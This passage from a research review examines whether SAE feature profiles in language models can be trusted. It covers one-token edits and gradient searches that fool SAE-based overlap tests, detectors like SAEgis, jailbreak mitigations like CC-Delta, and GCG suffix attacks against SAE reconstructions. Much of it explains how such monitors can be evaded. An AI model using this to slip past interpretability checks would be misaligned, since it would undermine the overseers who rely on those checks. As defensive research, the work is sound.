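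Suppose 20 features each overlap a target feature by 0.1, the target's threshold is 0.5, and an attacker raises each of the 20 features by 0.3. Each increase adds only 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03 to the target, but together they add 0.6, so the target switches on even though its own strength is zero.

Ordinary inputs rarely do this because their interference mostly cancels. If the 20 contributions had random signs, their sum would typically be around 0.13, and reaching 0.5 would require a deviation of nearly four standard deviations. An attacker can choose the signs so that the contributions add up. The profile may not show these nudges. If the 20 features also have thresholds of 0.5 and do not overlap each other, each stays at 0.3 and is recorded as inactive.

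In this example, an SAE feature activates even though what it is meant to detect is absent. The same arithmetic can cause this kind of error in the model if a later layer reads the target direction. If the SAE has no feature for that direction, the model's behavior may change while the profile stays the same.

Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, credit this mechanism to Elhage and colleagues' 2022 work on toy models. They tested whether it helps explain adversarial examples, which are inputs with tiny changes that fool a network. Their toy networks had to reconstruct 100 features after compressing them into 20 dimensions. Gorton and Lewis controlled the amount of superposition by varying how often the features were active. An attacker could change each input by up to 10% of the average input length.

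Networks with more superposition were generally more vulnerable, though vulnerability dipped where features had paired up in opposite directions. Making networks more robust also reduced their superposition, as Gorton and Lewis found when they trained networks on a mixture of clean and attacked inputs.

Gorton and Lewis found a similar pattern in ResNet18, an image classifier, though the evidence is less direct. Nobody can measure superposition exactly in a real network, so they used an SAE's reconstruction error as a stand-in. At the same sparsity, SAEs reconstructed activations more accurately for more robust versions of ResNet18. The researchers acknowledge that reconstruction error may be an incomplete measure, and that without a way to change superposition in real models, they cannot establish how much superposition contributes or rule out other causes.

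Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, could make more precise predictions because they knew the directions of their features. Their toy network had to decide which of several classes had the most evidence, after compressing the input into fewer dimensions than there were classes. They calculated the best possible attack from the overlaps between class directions and compared it with the attacks that an optimizer found. The two closely matched, with cosine similarities of 0.92 to 0.97. When the network had as many dimensions as classes, it learned directions at right angles to each other, and none of 1,000 attempted attacks succeeded.

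They also explained why attacks often transfer from one model to another. Strong correlations in the training data made separately trained networks arrange their features in nearly the same way, and 98% of attacks transferred. With uncorrelated data, the arrangements varied and only 5% transferred. This matters for overlap tests because an attacker who cannot see inside a model might still be able to exploit its interference by developing attacks on a similar one.

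The link was weaker in image classifiers but still clear. Stevinson and colleagues trained vision transformers, which have the same basic architecture as language models, and compressed their activations just before the final classification. With ten classes in two dimensions, the overlaps between class directions predicted much of how an attack affected the other classes, with a correlation of 0.89. With ten dimensions, the correlation fell to 0.16. They conclude that superposition is sufficient but not necessary for this kind of vulnerability, and that other weaknesses may dominate in other models. To extend the analysis to intermediate layers, where SAEs usually operate, researchers would first have to find the features.

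These experiments used toy networks and image classifiers, so they support the mechanism but don't show how large the effect is in a language model. One result from ResNet18 also suggests that an attack designed without regard to the SAE would be easy to notice. In the last stage of the network, a strong attack of this kind raised the average number of active SAE features from 126 to 351. Even if every original feature stayed active, the Jaccard index between the clean and attacked images would be only about 126/351, or 0.36. The overlap ratio could miss this change because it includes only the k strongest features, so weaker new features don't affect it, however many there are. The attack was built to fool the classifier, and nothing in its design limited the number of extra features.

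## Experiments that shift SAE profiles by changing the input

The attack on ResNet18 left obvious traces in the SAE, but it targeted only the classifier. An attacker who knows which SAE a test relies on can target the feature profile instead. Li, Srinivas and colleagues (2025) did this in *Interpretability Illusions with Sparse Autoencoders* by editing the text that a language model reads. In 2026, Li and colleagues published a revised version at EACL, a computational linguistics conference, with more datasets and tighter limits on the edits. No independent group seems to have repeated the attack on whole profiles, so most of the direct evidence comes from these two versions.

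### Robustness as an optimization problem

Li and colleagues imagine a perfect concept map that would assign every text its true meaning. An SAE can fail to match this map by giving very different profiles to texts that mean nearly the same thing, or by giving nearly the same profile to texts with unrelated meanings.

Since nobody can search over true meanings, they search over texts and count edits. Let d_x be the smallest number of token insertions, deletions and replacements that turns one text into another, and let d_z be 1 − r, where r is the overlap ratio of the two profiles. The two failures then become two objectives:

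maximize d_z(x₁, x₁′) subject to d_x(x₁, x₁′) ≤ ε

minimize d_z(x₁, x₂) subject to d_x(x₁, x₂) ≥ δ

If the maximum is large, a small edit can greatly change a profile, so an overlap test will reject harmless rewordings. The test will accept inputs it should not if the minimum is small, because very different texts can then share a profile.

These objectives lead to two kinds of attack. An untargeted attack edits x₁ to move its profile as far as possible from the original. A targeted attack picks an unrelated text x₂ and edits x₁ until its profile resembles that of x₂. The edited text remains far from x₂ in wording because of the triangle inequality. If the two texts were 15 edits apart, one edit leaves them at least 14 apart.

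Either attack can target the whole profile or a single feature. The overlap ratio measures success against the whole profile, while an attack on a single feature succeeds if the feature switches on or off as intended. In the revised version, the attacker may only replace one token or add one at the end. The search uses gradients to propose tokens and keeps the one that moves the profile furthest in the desired direction.

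### What one token can do

Li and colleagues attacked Gemma 2 2B and 9B, using JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, and Meta's Llama 3 8B, using TopK SAEs. Four datasets supplied contrasting texts:

- AdvBench: harmful requests, paired with benign prompts
- AG News: business headlines, paired with sports headlines
- SST2: positive film reviews, paired with negative ones
- Art & Science, which they generated themselves: sentences about art and the humanities, paired with sentences about science and technology

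For each combination of model, SAE and dataset, they selected 200 pairs whose profiles overlapped by less than 30% (35% for the 2B model). They attacked every token position separately and averaged the results.

On average, a one-token change nearly doubled the overlap with the unrelated target. In the untargeted attacks, overlap with the original text fell from 100% to roughly 20–30%, about as low as the overlap between the unrelated pairs of texts. A developer who blocked inputs with profiles similar to those of known attacks would have trouble catching attacks altered this way.

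The table shows three of the targeted attacks.

| Original text | Edit | Unrelated target | Overlap before | Overlap after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request for a tutorial on insider trading | "commit" became "Ethereum" | Question about analog watches | 28.7% | 57.9% |
| Headline about falling sales | "sales" became "defenses" | Headline about the runner El Guerrouj | 27.1% | 61.3% |
| Favorable film review | An opening bracket became "atividade", Portuguese for "activity" | Unfavorable film review | 29.2% | 67.3% |

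None of these is close to a full match. The sales headline lacked 72.9% of the target's features before the edit and 38.7% after it, so it gained a little under half of the missing features.

Single features were easier to control. Li and colleagues could manipulate over 60% of the ones they selected, and about 90% when they tried to switch a feature off. They also tried features with clear labels on Neuronpedia. In a sentence about a stabbed man who hurled a radio against a post, changing "several" to "Mesozoic" switched off a feature that had been active ten words later, on "hurled".

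When Li and colleagues had a target text, they switched off 82–95% of the features that were active on the original text but not on the target. When they had no target and chose the features most active on the original, they switched off only 23–34%. They suggest that some of these features are almost always on. With or without a target, they consistently failed to switch on the features with the lowest values on the original text, probably because many of those features are dead (no input activates them). This failure does little to protect an overlap test, because dead features never appear in a tested profile.

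The two versions differ on how well one-token replacements work against whole profiles. The first version reports gains of 25–32% relative to the starting overlap, which raised it from 30–33% to only about 40–42%. Adding one token at the end worked better, reaching roughly 52–55% on news headlines. But added tokens can't explain the near-doubling of overlap in the revised version, because they account for only one attempt in every 11 to 21 on prompts of AdvBench's usual length. The revision also used pairs with less initial overlap, which makes doubling easier but doesn't obviously make a replacement token more powerful.

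Li and colleagues describe the revised figures as averages over all positions, but in one passage they refer to the "best overlap achieved". If the figures are instead for the best position in each prompt, the two versions are more consistent with each other. An attacker would choose the best position anyway, so the higher figures are more relevant to security.

### Other layers and other models

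The first version includes results by layer for the Art & Science sentences, to which the attacker could append up to three tokens.

| Layer | Llama 3 8B, before and after | Gemma 2 9B, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 41.7% → 57.9% | 47.2% → 64.8% |
| 20 | 32.4% → 56.5% | 36.1% → 57.9% |
| 30 | 21.4% → 51.8% | 30.1% → 50.8% |
| 40 | (Llama has 32 layers) | 15.7% → 39.1% |

Later layers separate unrelated texts better, and the imitations reach a lower overlap there, so an overlap test might work better late in the model. But untargeted attacks also remove more of the original overlap in later layers. In Gemma 2 9B, they left 22% of it at layer 10 and 6% at layer 40. If ordinary rewording has a similar effect, a late-layer test would need a lower threshold, which would cancel some or all of the advantage. Li and colleagues didn't report how rewording affects different layers.

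Edits developed on one model also worked on another, though less well. Suffixes built for Llama raised the overlap on Gemma by 49% of its starting value, compared with 75% on Llama itself. Suffixes built for Gemma raised it by 46% on Llama, compared with 69% on Gemma. An attacker without access to the target model could build edits on a different model and keep about two-thirds of the effect with suffixes, or a little over half with single replacements.

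Some of this transfer may simply reflect the meaning of the added words. In one example, the original sentence is about Islamic architecture, the target is about self-driving vehicles, and the search found the suffix "UAV AMC algorithms". A UAV is a drone, so any competent model would represent a sentence ending in those words as partly about autonomous vehicles, and the attack doesn't need to exploit a quirk of the SAE to get that result.

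### Whether the model changed along with the profile

The architecture example raises a problem for the whole experiment, because a text's profile should change if an edit makes the model process the text differently. An overlap test gives a wrong result only if the profile moves towards the target while the model still processes the text as it did before, or at least differently from the target.

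To check this, Li and colleagues trained linear probes, simple classifiers that detect a concept from the model's activations. Each dataset had one concept: whether a prompt was harmful, whether a headline was about business, whether a review was positive, or whether a sentence was about art or the humanities. The probes were at least 90% accurate on the original texts. On 600 edited texts per probe, the share of missed detections rose by at most 4.5 percentage points, and for Llama 3 8B it didn't rise at all on three of the four datasets.

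The result for the harmful requests is worrying. The profile moved towards that of a benign prompt, but the activation still carried the information that the request was harmful. A developer looking only at the profile would have missed that information.

The result is weaker support for the more general claim that the edits did not change the model's activations much. The SAE's encoder is a fixed function, so the profile cannot change unless the activation does. A linear probe measures only one direction out of thousands, and the activation can change a lot in the others without changing the probe's output. Li and colleagues showed that the edits preserved one broad concept per dataset. They did not test whether the model would still refuse a harmful request after the edit, or whether it would respond to the edited request as it responds to the benign one.

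Li and colleagues appended "The previous sentence is about" to every text, so the model's continuation serves as its summary. Comparing these summaries is the nearest thing to a behavioral test. In the first version, they had GPT-4.1-mini compare the summaries from before and after successful attacks. It found no significant difference in 94–100% of cases with one changed or added token, and in 93–94% with three added tokens. GPT-4.1-mini agreed with human labels on 98 of 100 pairs.

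In most cases, the model kept describing the original subject even though its profile had moved towards another one. This is evidence against inferring behavior from a profile, at least when the threshold for a match is loose. Under a strict threshold, the profiles still differed too much to support the inference.

There were exceptions. In one, the attack appended words about differential geometry to a sentence describing a statue of a civil rights activist, and the model then summarized the sentence as being about the differential geometry of curves and surfaces. The profile and the behavior changed together, as an overlap test assumes.

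The appended words also limit the results. Li and colleagues read the profile only at the last appended word, just as the model was about to name the sentence's subject. That position suits comparing subjects, but a deployed test might read the profile where the model starts its answer, or at several positions. An edit that works at one position may not work at all of them. The shared ending probably also raises the overlap between every pair of texts, since some features will respond to those words whatever came before them.

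### When one token changes the meaning

The argument also depends on counting edits as a measure of meaning. Li and colleagues state this as an assumption. With d_c for the distance between two texts' true meanings, there should be positive constants L₁ and L₂ such that

L₁ · d_x ≤ d_c ≤ L₂ · d_x

for any two texts. If L₂ is small, changing one token can shift the meaning only slightly, so a large change in the profile must be the SAE's mistake.

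But one token can reverse a meaning, as in "Do not give the patient penicillin" and "Do give the patient penicillin." A large enough L₂ would still satisfy the formula, but the formula would then allow a one-token edit to change the meaning completely, and the conclusion about the SAE would no longer follow. In the left-hand inequality, L₁ has to be close to zero, because a good paraphrase can replace nearly every word and leave the meaning almost the same.

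Some of the published attacks do change the meaning. One edited headline is about declining defenses instead of sales, and it could well come from a sports page, as the target did. Other edits are less clearly real changes of subject. Replacing a bracket in a film review with a Portuguese noun makes the text odd, but it gives no obvious reason to treat a favorable review as an unfavorable one. An average over all these edits mixes justified changes in the profile with spurious ones, and the probes can separate them only for the one concept they detect.

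### The room left for a threshold

A useful overlap test must accept ordinary rewording, or it will flag nearly every new input. Li and colleagues therefore ran a control with no attacker. They prompted GPT-4.1-mini to replace one token with a synonym in 50 different ways and measured how much of the original profile remained.

| Model and number of SAE features | Overlap after one synonym |
|---|---|
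| Gemma 2 2B, 16,000 | 73.4% |
| Gemma 2 2B, 65,000 | 70.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 16,000 | 71.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B, 131,000 | 68.7% |
| Llama 3 8B, 131,000 | 66.2% |

Replacing a single word with a synonym reduced the overlap by about 30%. A threshold of 70% would reject the average synonym swap on two of these five SAEs and barely accept it on the other three.

Li and colleagues report that the highest overlap between a targeted attack and its unrelated target was only about 15 points below the synonym level. For the largest Gemma SAE, the overlap was about 54% for the attack and about 69% for synonyms. Any threshold has to fall between these two levels.

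How well it can do so depends on how widely individual scores vary, which the published averages don't show. Suppose, for illustration, that the scores in each group follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 8 points.

| Threshold | Synonym swaps accepted | Imitations accepted |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 45% | 2% |
| 61% | 84% | 19% |
| 53% | 98% | 55% |

At 70%, the test rejects nearly all imitations but also over half of the harmless edits. At 53%, it accepts nearly all harmless edits but also more than half of the imitations. The overlap between the two groups would grow with the amount of variation.

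Even the strict threshold looks less secure against an attacker who can keep trying. If each attempt has a 2.3% chance of success, 20 independent attempts have about a 37% chance of at least one success. Real attempts on the same prompt would not be independent, but an attacker could also choose the target. Li and colleagues assigned each text an unrelated target in advance, while an attacker facing a developer with thousands of tested inputs could imitate whichever one has the easiest profile to match.

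A developer could respond by testing more inputs, so that a reworded question is more likely to closely match a tested profile. This would allow a higher threshold, but each added profile gives the attacker another target to match.

Other kinds of harmless variation are even harder to distinguish from imitations. Karne's average for an English sentence and its Russian paraphrase converts to an overlap ratio of about 56%, nearly the same as for the imitations. The comparison is rough because the model, SAE and texts were different, but it suggests that a threshold loose enough to accept translations could also accept many imitations.

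### Paraphrases with no attacker

*Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity*, a separate study by Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), supports the synonym result using full paraphrases. They had GPT-4o rewrite texts and checked by hand that the meaning was unchanged. They trained TopK SAEs, mainly on GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and averaged the activations over each text. About 69% of the features active on a text were also active on its paraphrase, compared with about 45% on a paraphrase of a different text.

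The 69% is close to the synonym results, even though much more of the text had changed. Averaging over positions may have helped by smoothing out the effect of individual words. Only 24 points separate a harmless rewording from an unrelated input, even without any attempt to narrow the gap.

Huang and colleagues found that features active on at least half of their samples nearly always survived a paraphrase. In their larger, held-out set of texts, only 47% of features active on 0.5–5% of samples survived. This is a problem for an overlap test because common features keep the score high but are active on so many inputs that they provide little information about any one of them, while a feature for a specific danger is likely to be rare.

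The main cause was the number of features the SAE allowed to be active. When Huang and colleagues raised this from 32 to 128, survival of rare features fell by 14.8 points on average, whereas changing the total number of features changed survival by only about 2 points. Reconstruction improved over the same range, so a developer who picks an SAE for low reconstruction error may get less stable profiles.

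The size of the problem also varies between models. Rare features survived 93–99% of the time in Qwen2.5-1.5B but 65–67% in Gemma 2 9B.

Li and colleagues write that their findings are not "a verdict against SAEs" and propose that researchers look for ways to denoise the activations and isolate the reliable signals. Their attacks could help by identifying features that are easy to manipulate. In the abstract of the paper's first version, they warned that SAE representations may be ill-suited to monitoring and oversight. In the revised abstract, they limited this warning to SAEs without further denoising or postprocessing.

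Huang and colleagues tried to make profiles more stable by adding a training objective that keeps a text's active features ranked above their closest competitors on the paraphrase. Feature survival on true paraphrases rose from 69% to 75.5%, with almost no loss in reconstruction. But survival on mismatched paraphrases also rose, from about 45% to 51%, so the gap grew by only one point. The profiles became more stable, but comparing them separated related texts from unrelated ones only slightly better. Stability alone may therefore not be enough for an overlap test, which depends on that separation.

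Comparing only the strongest features looks more promising. Huang and colleagues sorted active features into eight equal groups by their distance from the cutoff. As expected with a threshold, the closest group dropped out most often, 94% of the time, compared with only 0.6% for the furthest. In their synonym control, Li and colleagues also found that no swap switched off the strongly active features they were tracking. Deliberate attacks did switch off some strongly active features, so a test restricted to them would tolerate rewording better but would not be immune to attack.

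Huang and colleagues also point out that two sets of active features can overlap heavily and still differ on the one feature that an audit is following. With 50 active features, a profile can lack only the one for harmful intent and still have an overlap ratio of 98%. Given how often Li and colleagues could switch off a chosen feature, an attacker may find switching off that one feature easier than imitating an unrelated profile.

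### Longer edits and better searches

A limit of one token is severe, because real attackers can write the whole prompt. They can also use more computing power than Li and colleagues, who had a single graphics processor. In the targeted attacks on whole profiles, Li and colleagues tried at most a few percent of the possible tokens at each position. They expect that more computation would make the attacks stronger.

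The first version's results show no large gain from adding three tokens instead of one. One added token reached 52–55% overlap on short news headlines, and three reached 51–57% on longer Art & Science sentences. The longer sentences were probably harder to shift, so this comparison is a poor measure of how much extra tokens help.

Research on feature visualization gives a better idea of what longer edits can do. Researchers try to write an input that activates a chosen feature as strongly as possible, to find out what the feature responds to. The same methods could help an attacker build a profile.

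Graham, Stevinson and colleagues (2025), in *ContextBench*, compared methods for rewriting passages of 10 to 100 tokens. One group of tasks covered 205 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B and a Llama model. The rewritten text had to activate the feature strongly and read naturally, because fluent text is more likely to occur in deployment and harder to detect. Among existing methods, language models asked to write suitable text produced fluent passages but missed the strongest activations, while gradient-based searches tended to produce awkward text. Graham and colleagues improved this trade-off by having a language model periodically rewrite the search's candidates, or by keeping the most effective tokens and having another model fill in the rest.

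Many of the attacks by Li and colleagues used tokens that stand out. One replaced "reconsider" with "IBarButtonItem", a programming term, in a sentence about sculpture. A simple filter for improbable text might catch that, and such tokens may also activate features that reveal them. Fluent imitations would be harder to filter, but they have not yet matched whole profiles.

Some searches succeeded through word choice rather than meaning. In one task, Graham and colleagues searched for text that would make economists in a story more likely to call a healthcare plan "rash" than "sound". The search inserted a nearly meaningless sentence mentioning shingles, fever and headache, which made "rash" more likely in its medical sense. This task measured the likelihood of the next word rather than an SAE feature, but Graham and colleagues note that a feature can also respond to particular words more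 than to a concept. If a tested profile contains many such features, an attacker could match part of it by borrowing vocabulary from a harmless text.

In *ADAPT*, Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) developed a stronger search for prompts of about 10 tokens. It first grows several promising prompts from the model's predictions, then refines them separately so that they don't all end up at the same mediocre solution. They tested it on 486 features from six layers of Gemma 2 2B. On 70.4% of the features, ADAPT achieved higher activation than Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the method Li and colleagues had adapted. Each run took about 80 seconds on one graphics processor.

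Cardoso and colleagues also examined why GCG falls short. They found that its gradients were a noisy guide to which tokens would help, and that runs from the same starting prompt often ended at quite different activations. Li and colleagues' three-token attacks are more likely to have missed better solutions than their one-token attacks, where the search was less likely to get stuck. The published overlaps are therefore best read as a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

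But matching a profile is harder than activating one feature. Cardoso and colleagues tried to activate pairs of features together and found that some pairs were incompatible, for instance when each feature responded only to its own narrow set of words. Other pairs combined well. For a feature about Marvel films and another about magnets, they found a prompt containing "Stark magnet", after the Marvel character Tony Stark. An attacker copying a tested profile knows that its features are compatible, because a real text activated all of them, but still has to activate them with a text that makes the attacker's request.

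Some results from the ADAPT experiments also favor SAEs. Three raters judged how clearly the optimized prompts showed the pattern that each feature was supposed to detect. For GCG prompts, clarity had a correlation of 0.645 with activation. Prompts that activated a feature more strongly than any example in the reference dataset nearly always contained a recognizable pattern, even though the search did not reward readable text. The relationship was less clear at lower activations.

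A very strong activation is therefore hard to produce without including something the feature really responds to, whereas a weak one is easier to get by accident or through interference. If an overlap test also compared activation strengths, an attacker would have to reproduce them too, which would probably require more of the target's actual content. Cardoso and colleagues did not test whole profiles, so we don't yet know how much harder comparing strengths would make imitation.

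## Detectors and defenses built on SAE features

An overlap test uses SAE features to decide whether an input is familiar enough to trust. Researchers have also used these features to defend against hostile inputs by flagging attacks, correcting the model's response to them, or running the model on SAE reconstructions in place of its own activations. To evade a detector, an attacker has to keep activations low on the features that signal an attack. To overcome a correction, the attack has to outweigh it, and to succeed against reconstructions, it has to work through what the SAE preserves.

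### Flagging attacks

*Sparse Autoencoders as Plug-and-Play Firewalls for Adversarial Attack Detection in VLMs* (2026) describes SAEgis, a detector for vision-language models, which take images as well as text. It looks for images whose pixels someone has altered slightly so that the model describes something that isn't there. The researchers trained SAEs on activations from Qwen2.5-VL-3B, then gave each feature a score on each image:

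score = (highest strength on any image token) × log(1 + number of image tokens where the feature is active).

SAEgis averages each feature's score over attacked images, subtracts its average over clean images, and keeps the 256 features with the largest difference. It then counts how many of these features are active per image token and flags the image if the count is too high. The threshold is set using only clean images, aiming for a 2% false positive rate.

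The best version averages the counts from three layers. The table compares it with a simpler detector that skips the SAE and checks whether an image's activations are closer to the average for clean images or for attacked ones. The last row averages the published results for attacks that weren't used to choose the features.

| Test images | SAEgis: attacks caught | SAEgis: flags that were correct | Without SAE: attacks caught | Without SAE: flags that were correct |
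|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same dataset, same attack | 97.0% | 97.7% | 98.6% | 97.6% |
| Different dataset | 96.2% | 93.1% | 99.9% | 71.4% |
| Different attack | 95.8% | 98.6% | 96.8% | 99.3% |

The SAE helped only when the images came from a different dataset, where it greatly reduced false alarms but didn't eliminate them. In the worst case, SAEgis learned its features from medical images and was then tested on ordinary ones. It caught every attack, but only 81.9% of the images it flagged were attacked. With 100 clean and 100 attacked images, that is about 22 clean images flagged instead of the intended two.

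Half the test images were attacks, which also makes both detectors look more useful than they would be if attacks were rare. If one image in 1,000 were an attack, a detector that caught 97% of attacks and wrongly flagged 2% of clean images would raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught.

How well SAEgis detected new attacks depended heavily on the layer it used. The researchers chose features using an older attack and tested them on two newer ones. SAEgis caught 28–58% of the new attacks at the layer that passes visual information to the language model, and 83–98% at the first vision layer. The researchers suggest that different attacks disturb textures and edges in similar ways but have different effects deeper in the model.

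None of these attacks was adaptive. All three methods target the vision-language model without regard to SAEgis, so even attacks new to the detector were not designed to evade it. An attacker who knew which 256 features SAEgis counts could try to keep them inactive. Li and colleagues often managed to do this with chosen features in text. Bailey and colleagues found in December 2024 that monitors of a model's internal states, including SAE-based ones, could miss behavior optimized to evade them.

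The SAEgis experiments also compared the size of the reconstruction error on clean and attacked images and found little difference. A profile omits this error, so a developer might try to strengthen an overlap test by also rejecting inputs whose error is unusually large. That would not have helped against these attacks, though it might expose others.

### Correcting the model

*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) uses SAE features to counter jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's refusals. Its method, CC-Delta, compares the features of a harmful request on its own with those of the same request inside a jailbreak prompt. It uses only the words of the request, which are identical in both, so any change in their features comes from the surrounding text.

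For each pair of a plain request and its jailbreak version, CC-Delta averages each feature's strength over the matching tokens and takes the difference. It discards features that change in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the jailbreak's format. It then uses a statistical test to select features that shift consistently in one direction, and ranks them by the size of the shift relative to its variation. At runtime, it moves the highest-ranked features back towards their values on the plain request. Effective corrections often needed tens to hundreds of features.

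Although the method uses an SAE to find the correction, it doesn't need one to apply it. If δ is the chosen change to the features, the corrected activation is

W_dec(z + δ) + b_dec + e = h + W_dec δ.

The defense adds the reconstruction error e back, so the result is the original activation plus a fixed vector, W_dec δ. It adds this vector whatever the input's feature profile, so an attacker gains nothing by making the profile look harmless. But the defense also leaves anything the attack carries in e unchanged.

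Assogba and colleagues tested four models on 12 jailbreak methods, using five of the methods to choose the features. They measured safety on a scale where 100 means no harmful help. They also measured general knowledge, instruction following and fluency. The table shows the safest settings that lowered none of these three scores by more than 10 points. Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) is a similar correction computed without an SAE.

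| Model | No defense | CC-Delta | CAA | OpenAI's moderation filter on prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.9 | 63.3 | 60.4 | 82.2 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 56.2 | 70.5 | 70.1 | 84.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 67.5 | 74.1 | 67.4 | 82.5 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 53.3 | 70.4 | 57.3 | 78.9 |

CC-Delta beat CAA on all four models, though barely on Gemma 2 9B. The external filter did better than both at this level of side effects. The comparison somewhat favors the filter, because the three measures of side effects don't count the harmless prompts it blocks.

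CC-Delta mainly harmed instruction following, which fell by 7–9 points at these settings, while general knowledge fell by less than 3. Stronger settings raised safety to about 99, but fluency fell to between 0 and 20 out of 100, leaving the model unable to write readable text.

Assogba and colleagues included one adaptive attack, PAIR, in which an attacking language model rewrites a prompt up to 20 times in response to the target model's replies. PAIR reduced the safety scores of undefended models to 17–22. With the same 10-point limit on side effects, CC-Delta raised the scores to only 25–36. With a 25-point limit, scores rose to 63–68 on three models but only 34 on Gemma 2 9B. CAA did worse on all four models.

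PAIR adapts to what the model writes, but it doesn't use the SAE or search for prompts that cancel the added vector. The result is better evidence than tests on fixed jailbreaks, though it doesn't show how well CC-Delta would work against an attacker with full access to the model.

In their analysis of Llama, all 25 of the highest-ranked features weakened when the request appeared inside a jailbreak, and only six were active there on any training example, even though the words of the request were the same. In an overlap test, the profile of a jailbroken request may therefore lack the features that a developer would use to recognize it.

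### Running the model on reconstructions

Saiyed, Sadiekh and Agarwal (2026), in *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Sparse Autoencoders*, replaced the activations h at one middle layer with the SAE's reconstructions ĥ, without changing the model's weights. Later layers then receive ĥ instead of h, so they cannot use the reconstruction error at that layer.

They attacked six models by adding a suffix of nonsense tokens to harmful requests, using two methods. GCG, the gradient search that Li and colleagues adapted, ran for 500 steps with 20 tokens. BEAST searches for suffixes without gradients. In the main comparison, both attacks were adaptive, meaning they optimized the suffix on the model with the SAE in place. GCG's median success rate fell from 55.0% on the ordinary models to 19.05% on the SAE versions, and BEAST's fell from 19.35% to 9.7%.

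The BEAST result is weak evidence of robustness because, on four of the six ordinary models, requests with BEAST suffixes produced fewer harmful replies than the same requests without a suffix.

GCG was a more serious attack, but its results also suggest that the search sometimes failed. The table gives the share of requests that produced harmful replies, and medians calculated from it differ slightly from the headline figures.

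| Model | Ordinary model, GCG suffix | SAE version, no suffix | SAE version, suffix built for ordinary model | SAE version, suffix built through the SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 53.2% | 8.3% | 7.1% | 23.9% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 77.3% | 1.8% | 9.2% | 38.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 74.8% | 33.5% | 38.5% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.5% | 26.1% | 22.5% | 14.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 43.1% | 10.1% | 18.1% | 5.5% |
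| Mistral 7B | 53.2% | 16.1% | 9.6% | 16.1% |

On Gemma 2 9B, the attack was four times as successful when the attacker knew about the SAE. On the two Llama models, the adaptive suffixes did worse than no suffix. A good search should do at least as well as no suffix, so the low success rates on Llama are probably due more to a weak search than to a strong defense.

An attacker who used whichever of the three approaches worked best on each SAE version would have a median success rate of about 25%, compared with 53% for GCG on the ordinary models. The defense still roughly halves the success rate, but this improvement is smaller than the one in the headline figures.

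Saiyed and colleagues extended GCG from 500 steps to 1,500 on 50 prompts. On the ordinary Llama model, the success rate of suffixes built through the SAE rose from 24% to 64%, while suffixes built for the ordinary model did no better against the version with the SAE. This is encouraging for defense against attackers who don't know the SAE is there, but attacks designed with the SAE in mind may not have reached their limit.

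### Sparsity and the cost of compression

Saiyed and colleagues varied the SAE's L0 at a fixed layer of Gemma 2 9B and found that sparser SAEs protected better against transferred attacks, which use suffixes built for the ordinary model.

| L0 | Success of transferred attacks |
|---|---|
| 11 | 0.9% |
| 36 | 3.2% |
| 68 | 14.4% |
| 138 | 15.6% |
| 310 | 21.2% |

The trend on Llama 3.1 8B was similar but much smaller, from 0.5% with 32 active features to 2.3% with 256. The SAE's position also mattered on Gemma 2 9B, where transferred attacks succeeded 0.9% of the time at layer 5 and 51.4% at layer 35.

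A sparser SAE uses fewer features to rebuild the activation, so it may remove the attack only because it removes more of all the information there. Saiyed and colleagues measured side effects only by counting harmful replies to requests without a suffix. A damaged model could do well on that measure because it gives fewer useful replies of any kind. They reported no test of knowledge, reasoning or instruction following, so someone would still have to check whether the model remains useful.

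Even by their measure, an SAE's reconstruction can weaken safety training. Inserting the SAE into Llama 3.1 8B raised the rate of harmful replies to plain requests from 18.8% to 26.1%. Across all six models, however, the average rate fell from 30.9% to 16.0%, so a large part of the apparent protection was present before anyone added an attack.

Assogba and colleagues tested the correction method, CC-Delta, with 13 Gemma Scope SAEs of different sparsity and found no consistent relationship between its success and either L0 or reconstruction quality. This makes sense because CC-Delta adds the reconstruction error back. It needs to find a useful direction, but unlike the reconstruction defense, it doesn't depend on what the SAE discards.

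### How profiles can be fragile while attacks are harder

These results seem to conflict with those of Li and colleagues, who could greatly change a profile by editing one token. If an SAE is so easy to disturb, it seems odd that passing a model's activations through one makes the model more robust.

The two experiments measured different things. Li and colleagues only had to change z, the SAE's feature activations, and their attack counted as a success even if the model still described the text as before. Saiyed and colleagues had to make the model write a harmful reply using only the reconstruction, ĥ, which requires specific changes to ĥ that later layers will turn into specific words. The feature activations can be unstable in thousands of directions, few of which produce the behavior an attacker wants.

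The same instability might help the defense. Features switch on and off abruptly, so a token that looks promising from its gradient may have quite a different effect once it is in the prompt. Saiyed and colleagues found signs that GCG, a gradient-based search, worked less well with the SAE in place. Its gradients barely changed direction between steps, and its final loss was 31% higher on Llama and 62% higher on Gemma 2 9B. The researchers interpret this as the SAE leaving fewer routes for an attack. It could also mean that this kind of search works poorly against SAEs and that a better search would succeed.

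Blocking the reconstruction error doesn't make the overlap test reliable, though, because at a threshold of 0.70, two profiles can match even when nearly a third of their active features differ. The attacks that succeeded through the SAE show that its features can produce harmful behavior.

A defense could instead use the overlap test in reverse, to block inputs whose profiles resemble those of known attacks. Saiyed and colleagues found some support for this. Adversarial suffixes had an average Jaccard index of 0.36 with one another, compared with 0.09 between suffixes and random text. They concluded that attacks converge on a shared set of features, which would explain why suffixes transfer between models.

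However, the random texts had an average Jaccard index of 0.33 with one another, almost as high as the suffixes' 0.36. The suffixes are clearly unlike the random texts, but they are hardly more alike than any other group of similar inputs. A Jaccard index of 0.36 also corresponds to an overlap ratio of only about 0.53, so a blocking rule with a threshold of 0.70 would miss the typical new suffix if it had only one known suffix to compare it with.

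### Whether SAE features beat a simple probe

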